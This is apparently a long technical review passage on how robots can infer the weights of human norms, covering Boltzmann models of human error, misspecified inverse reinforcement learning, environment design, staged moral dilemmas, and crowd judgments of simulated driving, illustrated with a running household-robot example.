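### Whether human errors follow the Boltzmann pattern

Experiments support the idea that people make worse errors less often. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, used choices with objectively correct answers, so they didn't have to guess what people wanted. Errors became gradually more common as the expected values of the options moved closer together.

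*Noise and Bias* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani, 2025) shows that the size of the difference between options only partly explains people's errors. In one experiment, people had to revise their beliefs in light of new information, and a tempting rule of thumb was to ignore the information and choose whatever had been more probable beforehand. In another, people chose between lotteries, and the rule was to take a certain payment if there was one. The researchers sorted the choices by whether the rule led to the best option, led to a worse one or did not apply. Within each group, errors became rarer as the difference between the options grew. But for the same difference, people erred more often when the rule led to a worse option than when it led to the best one.

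Habits could affect norms in the same way. If the resident always went through the bedroom before her partner started working nights, her old habit conflicts with the norm and she will slip more often. A robot whose model omits the habit will infer too low a weight for that norm. If she had a habit of walking around the rug, the robot would infer too high a weight for the norm about the rug.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses older experiments on how people revise probabilities. A logit model, which has the same form as the two-option Boltzmann formula, approximated people's choices well and predicted how those choices would change when the experiment changed. However, people's errors were not always random noise around the right answer. The share of people who reasoned correctly apart from random noise ranged from 32 to 77 per cent in one set of experiments. In another study, it was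 45 per cent in the first experiment and zero in the second, which was conducted online. The Boltzmann formula can therefore describe the noise in someone's choices even when the values behind those choices are wrong.

The clearest evidence against a fixed *β* comes from raising the stakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems with a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130, the larger of which was more than their typical monthly income. In a choice between two options, a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed *β* who erred 40 per cent of the time at the lower stakes would practically never err at stakes 100 times higher. The students spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems when the bonus was large, but their error rates did not change significantly in five of the six tasks. Error rates at the highest stakes were between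 40 and 90 per cent.

Many students probably didn't know how to solve these hard problems, whereas the resident knows how to avoid a rug. Higher stakes reduced errors in only one task, a test where the quick intuitive answer is wrong. Stepping on the rug in haste is more like an error on that test. So it is reasonable to expect people to take more care with serious norms when their slips come from haste, but not when they come from confusion about what the norm requires.

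*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds the theoretical objection that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly how good every action is, so the model does not describe someone with limited reasoning ability. The same paper studies demonstrators who are still learning and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state. Mistakes give information about weights only if their frequency depends on how bad they are, but a newcomer to the flat might make minor and serious mistakes equally often until she learned to avoid both.

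### Giving less weight to unreliable choices

One response is to let *β* vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this when training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they set

*β* = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

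where *θ* is a threshold and *k* determines how sharply *β* falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a *β* near 0 and has little influence. In their tests, where the simulated annotators usually picked the biased answer three times out of four, this made the trained models less likely to prefer biased answers.

Horter and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to demonstrations, but this would also affect the estimates of norm weights. Suppose a robot has seen the resident keep a norm 1,000 times and break it once. With *β* = 1 throughout, the most likely weight is 6.9. If the robot decides that she was distracted when she broke the norm and sets *β* to 0.01 for that occasion, the estimate rises to 12.1. Discounting the slip completely would leave only the occasions when she kept the norm, and the estimate would again have no upper limit. The adjustment is correct if she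 was distracted, but if she wasn't, the robot has discounted its only evidence that the norm has a moderate weight.

### How a wrong model of the demonstrator affects the weights

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the Boltzmann model is reliable for a wider range of human behaviour than a model that assumes people always act optimally. How much wider depends on what the robot needs to know. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model will still identify the best policies if the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others. The forgetful resident does this because she keeps both norms on at least 97 per cent of occasions, so the robot would still be right to keep both norms on ordinary days.

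In a dilemma, the robot must also rank the norm-breaking options correctly. Skalse and Abate's conditions for this are much stricter. If rewards can take any form, the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner's only mistake is the value of *β*. That value may differ between people with different rewards, but each person's value must be the same for the rug and the bedroom. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no such guarantee if it is wrong about the demonstrator in any way. The example of the forgetful resident shows that the robot can get the ranking wrong even when it already knows the norms.

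Researchers disagree about how worrying small mistakes are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very slightly wrong model can produce very large errors in the reward. One of its proofs relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, which Skalse and Abate accept is unlikely. But very heavy norms cause a similar problem. With *β* = 1, weights of 8 and 800 give violation rates that differ by only one in 3,000, so a tiny error in the rate can change the inferred weight a hundredfold.

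Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases in which a nearly correct model leads to a large error, but these involve biases aimed at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition that they consider mild, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model of the demonstrator

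The model's error is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's true policy and the assumed policy. The constant *c* is a lower bound on how sharply each action's log-probability curves as the reward changes. In experiments with simulated biases and with data from people playing a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

For norms, however, *c* can be very small. In the two-option formula, the curvature is *β*²*p*(1 − *p*), the same as the information per opportunity. With *β* = 1, the multiplier 2/*c* is about 113 if no weight is above 4, but about 325,000 if weights can be as high as 12. The forgetful resident doesn't meet the condition, because at high weights her violation rate hardly depends on the weight. The optimistic result is therefore most useful for norms that people break fairly often.

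Chan and colleagues found that a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann errors could do worse than one that learned nothing and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because she hasn't considered a larger one further away, and the learner would conclude that she values the two about equally. But a model with the right kind of error often worked much better than the Boltzmann model, even if the strength of the error was wrong.

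A suitable model of the forgetful resident would include lapses as well as Boltzmann errors. A single violation rate can't determine both the lapse rate and the weight, but the two explanations predict different behaviour when the bedroom route becomes a shortcut. If the route saved 6 steps, a resident with a weight of 3.5 and no lapses would take it about 93 per cent of the time, while one with a weight of 8 who forgets 6 per cent of the time would take it about 17 per cent of the time. Observing error-prone people in several environments can therefore distinguish explanations that fit their behaviour in one environment equally well.

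## Changing the environment to expose the weights

The resident of the first flat could walk to the front door a thousand more times without showing whether she gives more weight to the norm about the rug or the one about the bedroom. But if boxes blocked the corridor, as in the overflowing tap example, a single trip to the bathroom would show which norm she would rather break. Observing her in a second environment can therefore reveal more than any amount of further observation in the first. Researchers have studied how a learner or a teacher should choose that environment.

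### Early work on choosing the tasks

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity about rewards into two parts. One part concerns only how we write the reward down, such as the choice of units, and no experiment can remove it. The other arises because the environments tried so far don't distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Trying more environments can remove this second part, which includes the ranking of the rug and the bedroom.

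Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who does many tasks, each with its own reward, but who brings the same hidden concerns to all of them, such as health, money and "not violating moral and legal principles". If the learner sets the tasks, it can find the hidden rewards by binary search. For example, if the weight of the rug norm is between 0 and 100 steps, the robot first arranges a trip on which crossing the rug saves 50 steps. If the resident crosses, the weight is at most 50, and if she doesn't, it is at least 50. Each further trip halves the range, so seven trips narrow it to less than one step.

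This search needs no norm conflict, because it makes breaking each norm convenient. But the learner must know the maximum weight in advance, as Amin and colleagues assume. If she would never cross the rug to save effort, the search ends at whatever maximum the designers chose.

Amin and colleagues also consider a robot that can't choose its tasks. The robot acts, and the person gives a demonstration only when the robot does something clearly worse than she would have done. They prove that the number of such mistakes is at most of order *d*² log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of unknown weights and *ε* is the smallest loss that counts as a mistake. A robot that gets the same task every day soon stops making mistakes, but it may not have learned the weights, so it may make its next mistake in its first dilemma. The bound isn't very reassuring if that dilemma is serious, because a stained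 rug and an injured person would each count as one mistake.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) request each demonstration in the environment where they expect the learner's current reward estimate to do worst. In their example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze with patches of lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze would show only the nearest goal. After watching the expert in three mazes, each chosen based on the earlier demonstrations, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. In the flat, this rule would pick the blocked corridor over the ordinary trips, where the same path is best under all the feasible weights.

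### What one layout cannot supply

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about what remains undetermined even after unlimited feedback in one environment. Every path has a list of counts, which in the flat are steps, rug crossings and bedroom entries. Subtracting one path's counts from another's gives a feature difference. The span of an environment is the set of all lists of numbers we can build by scaling and adding the feature differences between its available paths.

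The theorem compares two environments with the same features and the same true weights. If the second environment has a feature difference outside the span of the first environment's feature differences, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but contradict feedback from the second.

Suppose the rug lies just inside the bedroom door, so that nobody can break one norm without breaking the other. Every feature difference then has the same number for rug crossings as for bedroom entries. If the true weights (*a*, *b*) are (5, 7), the wrong weights (8, 4) also add up to 12 and give every path the same score as the true ones. Moving the rug to the hall and blocking the corridor forces a norm conflict, because the resident must now either cross the rug or go through the bedroom. The rug route differs from the bedroom route by one more crossing and one fewer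 entry, or (0, 1, −1), and no combination of the old differences produces this. With the true weights she crosses the rug, whereas with (8, 4) she would go through the bedroom.

The proof follows the same steps for any two environments. It finds a change of weights that makes no difference in the first environment, then makes that change large enough to reverse a preference in the second. The theorem allows negative weights, but norm weights can't be negative. If the route across the rug were 13 steps shorter than the route through the bedroom, the resident would cross the rug however the total of 12 was divided between the norms. We couldn't infer the division from her choice, even though the new layout satisfies the theorem's condition. A useful conflict has to be close enough that different plausible weights lead to different choices.

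The theorem also doesn't explain the ambiguity in the resident's original flat. There she could independently step on the rug, enter the bedroom or walk in circles, so the span already includes every combination of the three counts. Her ranking remains unknown because an optimal demonstrator's choices don't necessarily show how she ranks the paths she rejects. With the boxes in place, every path open to her breaks a norm, so her choice shows which of those paths she prefers.

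### Demonstrations compared with other feedback

This limit on demonstrations also appears when Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback. A person can demonstrate a path, say which of two paths is better (a comparison), correct a path the robot has taken, or press an emergency stop. Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave a smaller feasible set than demonstrations do. The proof requires two suboptimal paths whose order does not follow from the demonstrations, such as the route across the rug and the route through the bedroom when a detour is open. Under similar conditions, comparisons also leave a smaller feasible set than corrections or emergency stops do.

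Demonstrations do better when feedback is scarce. Larian and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two features, using randomly drawn feedback and budgets of 1 to 20 queries. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible set at every budget, and comparisons came close only at about 15 queries or more. One demonstration counts as one query but gives an inequality for every alternative action at every state along the path, while one comparison gives a single inequality. For norms, however, more inequalities don't always narrow the weights further. One well-chosen comparison could show whether the rug or the bedroom matters more, even when a hundred inequalities from detours would not.

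### Choosing layouts for a teacher

Larian and colleagues use these ideas in a teaching method called hierarchical set cover optimal teaching. The program first lists every inequality that any piece of feedback could produce in any of the training layouts, and removes duplicates. It then repeatedly picks the layout that could supply the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen layouts cover the whole list. It chooses individual pieces of feedback within those layouts in the same way. Finally, the learner fits weights to the feedback.

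If one of the training layouts forces the demonstrator to break either the rug norm or the bedroom norm, the list includes an inequality that ranks the two. Demonstrations that follow every norm can't provide this inequality, so a program that uses only demonstrations has to choose that layout, or another in which the demonstrator breaks a norm, before it can finish.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, one of plain 6 × 6 grids and the other of grids with lava. The lava grids had four features, with true reward weights of −1 for distance from the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. In each set, they held out 10 layouts for testing and taught on the rest. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds and compared the method with uniform teaching, which spreads the same number of queries at random over the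 training layouts.

On the plain grids, the learner had no regret in the held-out layouts with any kind of feedback, so it did as well as a learner with the true weights. On the lava grids, its regret was close to zero. The main exception was the emergency stop, which left an average regret of 0.188 in a set of maps covering all 50 lava layouts, compared with zero for each of the other kinds of feedback. Uniform teaching left more regret in both domains.

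The table shows the average number of layouts that each method used.

| Feedback | Plain grids, chosen layouts | Plain grids, uniform teaching | Lava grids, chosen layouts | Lava grids, uniform teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Uniform teaching used slightly more layouts and still did worse, so varying the layouts was not enough on its own. Its feedback covered only a small fraction of the possible inequalities. The chosen feedback covered all of them, but the program keeps choosing feedback until it does, so the regret in held-out layouts is better evidence that the method works.

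In the lava results, emergency stops worked better than comparisons under uniform teaching, because people stop a robot when it is about to enter lava. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differ in their contact with lava. Similarly, if a robot asked the resident to compare random pairs of walks through her flat, few pairs would set one norm against another.

The teacher in these tests is a program that already knows the true weights and uses them to work out which inequalities each layout would give. A designer who had norm weights in this form could give them to the robot directly, so the results are more useful as a measure of how little teaching could be enough. Brown and Niekum make this point about optimal teaching in general, which gives a lower limit on the number of questions a learner without the weights would have to ask.

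### Curvature and the response of behaviour to the weights

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose the environment without being given the weights. Their demonstrator makes random errors, much like a Boltzmann-rational one, and the learner is given her level of reliability. For each environment, the learner calculates a curvature, which measures how strongly her behaviour would respond to a change in the weights in a particular direction, such as raising *b* while leaving *a* alone, or raising one and lowering the other.

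Formally, the curvature is the second derivative of the best value the demonstrator can achieve, where that value includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. If she always starts in the same place and her actions have certain effects, it has a simpler form:

curvature in a direction = *β* × variance of the change in cost across her paths

The change in cost is how much more each path would cost if the weights moved one unit in that direction. If only some of her usual paths would cost more, she would shift towards the others, and a learner could detect the shift. If every available path would cost the same amount more, the variance is zero and her behaviour would not change, so no number of demonstrations in that environment could reveal the change in weights. When actions have deterministic effects, these undetectable changes are the ones that make no difference to any comparison in the environment's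 span.

The layout of the flat can greatly affect how much the robot learns from each trip. Suppose *β* is 1 and the weights are 8 for the rug and 12 for the bedroom. When the resident can easily keep both norms, the curvature for *b* is 0.000006, the same as the information per opportunity from slips for a norm of weight 12. When the corridor is blocked, she has to break one of the norms. She chooses the bedroom 1.8 per cent of the time, so the curvature for the difference *b* − *a* is 0.018, nearly 3,000 times as large. The robot could then estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5 from 226 trips, instead of more than 650,000 opportunities for each norm.

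A better layout would make the route through the bedroom 4 steps shorter than the route across the rug. The resident would then choose each route half the time, the curvature would be 0.25, and 16 trips would be enough. But no version of the blocked corridor gives any information about *a* + *b*. She always breaks exactly one norm, so adding 1 to both weights adds 1 to the total penalty of every path. To find out how many steps either norm is worth, the robot needs a layout in which she can keep both.

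### Selecting environments in two phases

The best layout depends on the weights the robot is trying to learn. Saving 4 steps is ideal only because the weights differ by 4, which the robot doesn't know at the start. Villin and colleagues therefore split the learning into two phases. In the first, the learner requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reasonably reliable. In the second, it uses this estimate to calculate the curvature of every environment, and picks the one where another demonstration would add the most curvature relative to what it has already accumulated. After each new demonstration, it updates its estimate and chooses again.

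Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst regret across the available environments falls roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The error in the weights falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√*n*, but near the true weights regret grows with the square of that error. The rate at which regret falls does not depend on how many environments the learner can choose from. A learner that kept visiting them all in turn would waste demonstrations on environments that provided no new information.

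The length of the first phase depends on the number of environments and on the curvature in the direction they reveal least about. If every available layout let the resident avoid the bedroom as easily as in the example, the curvature for *b* would stay around 0.000006. The guarantee would still hold, but only after an impractically long first phase. The theory does not cover perfectly optimal demonstrators, because it relies on random errors to reveal the weights.

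For environments outside the available set, the regret bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term comes from directions in which every available environment has zero curvature. For example, a robot trained only in homes without pets could not learn the weight of the norm against letting the cat out. The bound has a further term if the demonstrator is mistaken about her own goals, because the learner then learns her mistakes too.

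### How many demonstrations the selection saved

Villin and colleagues' clearest result comes from a simulation with 100 mazes, each a 7 × 7 grid with three goals. Learners that chose their mazes by curvature from the beginning needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that learners visiting the mazes in turn reached after 100. The claim that the approach can need five times fewer demonstrations is based on this result. But the proof doesn't cover those learners, because they skipped the first phase, which it requires. Learners that spent a third of their demonstrations on that phase caught up only after about 60.

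In another test, Villin and colleagues had learners choose among ten randomly generated environments and controlled how much the environments differed. Choosing gave no advantage when all ten revealed the same information about the reward, but it helped when the environments differed in irregular ways. After 100 demonstrations, the worst regret in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for learners that chose by curvature from the start and 0.136 for those that used both phases. It was 0.165 with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, 0.196 for learners that took the environments in turn, and 0.244 for those that stayed in one.

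The learners often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the cells she can reach. Making it impossible to keep all the norms is useful for a similar reason, since it shows what she prefers when her first choice is unavailable. However, all the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, and a real person who couldn't reach a goal might stop moving instead of wandering.

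### Which conflicts to stage

Both methods assume that the learner already has the right list of features, which is a strong assumption for norms. *Virtual Morality* recounts that most people approve of switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it, although this also kills one person to save five. A learner that counted only deaths could not fit both judgments with any weight. It would need a separate feature for using force against someone, and staging more choices between different numbers of deaths would not supply that feature.

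Somebody also has to decide which conflicts to stage. In the worst case, a choice between two norms rules out no more than half of the remaining rankings, so ranking ten norms can take 22 or more staged conflicts, even if the demonstrator never errs. The robot would need further conflicts to learn how far apart the weights are, and people may not have the patience for that many.

Some conflicts are easy to stage. Boxes in the corridor can make the resident walk over the rug, and nobody will mind much. But a car maker can't put a driver on a public road where every option injures someone. Brown and Niekum note that a teaching method could penalize demonstrations more heavily if they are dangerous for the teacher. The method would then favour a safer layout if one gave the same information. If only a dangerous layout could rank two norms, either the teacher would have to face the danger or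 the ranking would stay undetermined. Staging a choice between small risks would be less dangerous, but it would still expose someone to harm.

People may also behave differently because they know they are teaching. Brown and Niekum cite experiments by Mark Ho and colleagues in which people performed a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it. A resident who wants to make the rule about the bedroom obvious might take a much longer detour than usual. A robot that treated the detour as ordinary behaviour would set its lower limit on the weight too high.

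### Conduct in staged and simulated dilemmas

Psychologists have staged real dilemmas with limited harm. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants had to choose between letting two people receive painful electric shocks and shocking a third person instead. They faced this choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the harm more fairly.

These switches are a problem for anyone who wants to infer fixed weights. If the weights and the options stay the same, a person who never errs has no reason to switch unless she is indifferent. A learner that assumed Boltzmann errors would treat the switches as noise, because people who chose their less preferred option 21 per cent of the time would also switch in a third of cases. It would conclude that they cared only slightly more about one outcome than the other, when many of them cared about who had already suffered.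 To represent that concern, the learner would need another norm, against harming the same person twice.

Deception lets researchers stage a dilemma without the harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, researchers asked people to choose between giving an electric shock to one mouse and letting five other mice receive it, without telling them that the shocks were fake. This could work once in a laboratory, but a household robot that had to learn dozens of weights this way would soon lose the resident's trust, and her later choices would no longer show what she does when the harm is real.

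Simulators avoid both the harm and the deception. Villin and colleagues point out that a driving simulator can vary road conditions cheaply, and *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* notes that virtual reality lets researchers watch people break rules in ways that would be impossible to study in the real world. But the setting may affect what people do. In several experiments the paper describes, people were more willing to sacrifice one person for many in virtual reality than in a written version of the same scenario. In another, 90 per cent of participants diverted a virtual trolley to kill one person instead of five, in line with earlier answers to written versions.

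A robot that learned from the written answers in those later studies would have given the norm against harming the one person a higher weight than a robot that learned from what people did in virtual reality. These studies compare virtual reality with writing, so they don't show which weight would better predict what people do on a real track. In the shock experiments, which included real choices, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did to other people but not what they did to mice.

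## Asking people to judge staged conflicts

The robot can watch the resident choose between the rug and the bedroom only when the corridor is blocked and she has to break one of her norms. It could instead show her two short animations, one of somebody crossing the rug and one of somebody entering the bedroom while a person sleeps there, and ask which is more acceptable. This avoids waking anyone, and it also works for conflicts that would be too dangerous to create in real life, such as a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car.

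Learners usually treat the answer as another noisy choice. They use the two-option Boltzmann formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when they apply it to comparisons. If the two routes are equally long and *β* is 1, then

probability that she prefers the rug crossing = 1/(1 + exp(*a* − *b*))

The probability is 88 per cent with weights of (5, 7) and practically zero with (50, 7). A single answer distinguishes these two pairs, which the resident's ordinary trips could never do.

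One answer gives much less information about how far apart the weights are. A preference for the rug crossing fits weights of (5, 7) nearly as well as (5, 70). To measure the ratio, the robot has to vary the amounts, for example by asking whether one entry into the bedroom is worse than two crossings of the rug, then three, then four. If her answer changes between three and four, and penalties add up, *b* is between three and four times *a*.

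### Learning norms from demonstrations and weights from answers

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations to learn what people care about and comparisons to learn how much each concern should count. Their program first fits a separate reward function to each of several people's demonstrations. It uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one neural network imitates the demonstrator and a second, which learns to tell the imitation from the original, supplies the reward. The program then divides each reward by the imitator's total reward, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are large.

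In the second stage, the program looks for the weights to use when adding these rewards together. It keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. At the start, every set of non-negative weights up to a fixed overall size is equally likely. The program trains an agent for a while on the average weights, and an expert then compares two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of the expert's choice under that set, rescales the results to add up to 1, and resumes training with the new average.

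The program also chooses which pairs of recordings to ask about. For each pair, it calculates how much of the current distribution over weights each of the two possible answers would remove, and scores the pair by the smaller amount. The highest possible score is 0.5, when the distribution is evenly split between the two answers.

In the flat, if all feasible weights up to 100 are equally likely, a question about the rug and the bedroom would score about 0.49. A question about the rug and the 12-step detour would score about 0.007, because the detour is better under every feasible weight. The program would therefore ask about the norm conflict.

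But the method can only show people pairs of recordings taken from the agent's own behaviour during training. A robot that already follows both norms in an unobstructed flat will seldom produce one recording that breaks the first norm and another that breaks the second. To reduce this problem, Peschl and colleagues reward the agent for varied behaviour. They also suggest that a separate exploring agent could help where informative events are rare.

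In the first test, a simulated robot had 75 time steps to fight a fire and lead six lost people to safety. The designers wrote the reward for firefighting, and the program learned the reward for rescue from 50 demonstrations. A simulated expert always preferred the recording in which the robot saved more people, and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 of the expert's answers, the robot saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire.

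An agent trained with an older method, which learns the whole reward from comparisons, saved 5.62 people after 1,000 answers but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. The older method had neither the demonstrations nor the designers' reward, so the difference mostly arises because ranking concerns is easier when the learner can already recognise them.

The second test included a conflict between demonstrators. One helped people, the other cleaned dirty tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. The robot also had to deliver packages, and it didn't have time to do everything. Neither demonstrator showed how many dirty tiles would justify neglecting one person. The simulated expert had a target mix, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned, and preferred whichever recording came closer to it. After 25 of these choices, the robot came close to most of the target mixes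 that Peschl and colleagues tried.

However, this method gives one weight to each demonstrator's whole reward rather than to each norm. Suppose the first demonstrator's reward is 1 for each person helped minus *v* for each broken vase, and the second's is 1 for each clean tile minus *v* for each broken vase. With weights *w₁* and *w₂*, the combined reward is

*w₁* × people helped + *w₂* × tiles cleaned − (*w₁* + *w₂*)*v* × vases broken

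A broken vase counts for at least *v* times as much as helping a person, whatever the expert answers. The number *v* comes entirely from the demonstrations. If both demonstrators could easily walk around the vases, *v* is as undetermined as the resident's weight for the rug, and more comparisons cannot lower it.

Another experiment by Peschl and colleagues shows this rigidity. They gave the program 25 answers that always favoured the recording with more broken vases, and the robot still broke fewer as training went on. They present this as protection against malicious answers, but say it works only if every demonstrator's reward leads to safe behaviour. The same rigidity would also prevent correction by an honest expert who thought the robot was neglecting people to protect vases.

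In all these tests, formulas supplied the answers. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 50 answers with random ones, the robot's mix moved sharply away from the target. With three tenths of the answers random, the program still did slightly better than one that chose its questions at random but got perfect answers. Real people may also be inconsistent in ways that random noise does not imitate.

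### Judgments of simulated drives

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected answers from real people. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios selected to bring out trade-offs between driving rules. Experts had written 14 rules, each with a score for how badly a drive breaks it. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4 per cent broke none, so the drives were almost the opposite of the resident's trips.

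Sixty-five annotators watched pairs of videos in which the car went through the same scenario in two ways, and picked the more reasonable drive. Each annotator had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Helou and colleagues collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the drive in which the car hits the vehicle. Recordings of careful drivers could not have shown this preference directly, because careful drivers hit neither.

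Helou and colleagues compared the crowd's answers with a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. A rulebook ranks rules, but it can also leave two of them incomparable, with no preference between breaking one and breaking the other. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. Under the paper's definition, one drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranking rule less badly.

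We can naturally describe the resident's trips by treating her two norms as incomparable. A rulebook that does this and ranks both norms above saving effort explains every detour she makes, but it doesn't determine what she should do when the tap overflows and the norms conflict.

The experts' rulebook ranked collisions with vulnerable road users first and collisions with vehicles second. Helou and colleagues compared two drives by the highest-ranking rule each one broke, and preferred the drive whose rule ranked lower. If that rule was the same for both drives, they preferred the one with the smaller violation.

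The rulebook could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because the choice was between passing too close to a vehicle on the left and passing too close to one on the right. In one of these pairs, 11 of 14 annotators preferred the same drive, so people can have a preference where experts declined to state one. On the pairs it could compare, the rulebook matched the crowd's overall verdict 78.9 per cent of the time. The median annotator agreed with that verdict 84.1 per cent of the time.

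The table compares the rulebook with two models trained on the crowd's answers. Logistic regression fits a weight for each rule and adds up the weighted violations. A random forest combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret. Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree for the pairs that the rulebook could not compare.

| Model | Agreement on all pairs | Pairs on which annotators split 60–40 or closer | Pairs on which more than 90% of annotators agreed |
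|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

Learned weights and a ranking written in advance agree with the crowd about equally often, but they disagree with it on different pairs. Both logistic regression and the random forest preferred hitting the pedestrian to hitting the vehicle in the pair described above. About 14 per cent of the pairs included a collision, and a model trained to maximise accuracy gains no more from correctly judging a pair in which someone is run over than from correctly judging one about lane position. Its overall agreement with the crowd is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a serious dilemma.

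The rulebook ranked the two collisions in the right order but failed on a milder conflict. One drive passed much too close to a vehicle on the right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which breaks a higher-ranking rule. All 14 annotators preferred the second drive. A strict ranking with the wrong-side rule on top always places the first drive higher, however small the breach. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranking rule when they fall below some threshold, which a program could learn from the data.

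Some disagreements came from how the experts measured violations. In one pair of videos, the car passed pedestrians slowly in one and much faster in the other. By the experts' formula, the slow pass was the worse violation, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred it. Changing the rule's weight would not fix this, since both drives break the same rule. The formula has to give more importance to speed.

### Agreement is a poor measure of importance

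The size of a majority is not a reliable measure of the difference between two weights. If we treat the 34 annotators who compared the two collisions as one Boltzmann-rational person with *β* = 1, a split of 29 to 5 implies that hitting the pedestrian is worse than hitting the vehicle by ln(29/5), or about 1.8 units, and the 33 to 1 split over passing speed implies a difference of about 3.5 units. The speed of a pass would then matter twice as much as whether the car hits a person or a vehicle, which hardly anybody believes.

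The calculation goes wrong because people can disagree for reasons unrelated to how much is at stake. Helou and colleagues say their simulator did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so the five annotators in the minority may have misunderstood the video. Or the annotators may have considered something else about the drive, such as how the car came to be in that position. Disagreement, like slips, measures weights only if it becomes rarer as the stakes rise.

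Unanimous answers create the opposite problem. When all 14 annotators prefer the same drive, the most likely difference in cost has no upper limit, just as a norm's weight has none if the resident never slips. More than 90 per cent of the annotators agreed on 763 of the 1,682 pairs, so for nearly half the data a learner can be fairly sure which drive people prefer but not by how much. The pairs have to vary in severity to show where people's preferences change.

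### Fitting the priorities to the judgments

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same judgments to adjust the priorities of a larger rulebook with 19 rules. They say these rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they made the search manageable by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as keeping clear of other vehicles, social interpretability (driving predictably) and precautionary measures. Progress and passenger comfort come last, and they left these two out of the comparison with the crowd's judgments because of limitations in the data.

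Their algorithm starts from this default order and counts how often that order agrees with the annotators. It tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement the most, and repeats until no swap helps. A more conservative version swaps only groups next to each other in the ranking.

Chang and colleagues fitted a separate order for each of the 92 scenarios, because priorities may depend on the situation. For an ambulance on an emergency call, for example, progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road. The default order agreed with the crowd on 81.0 per cent of pairs. Fitted orders raised this to 85.1 per cent with adjacent swaps and 86.0 per cent with any swaps. No order of the groups could exceed 86.0 per cent, and the search reached it in two rounds.

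This is weaker evidence of context-dependent priorities than it looks. Five percentage points amount to about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. For each scenario, the program chose among the 24 possible orders of the four groups it could move, using only about 18 pairs on average, and the scores appear to come from those same pairs.

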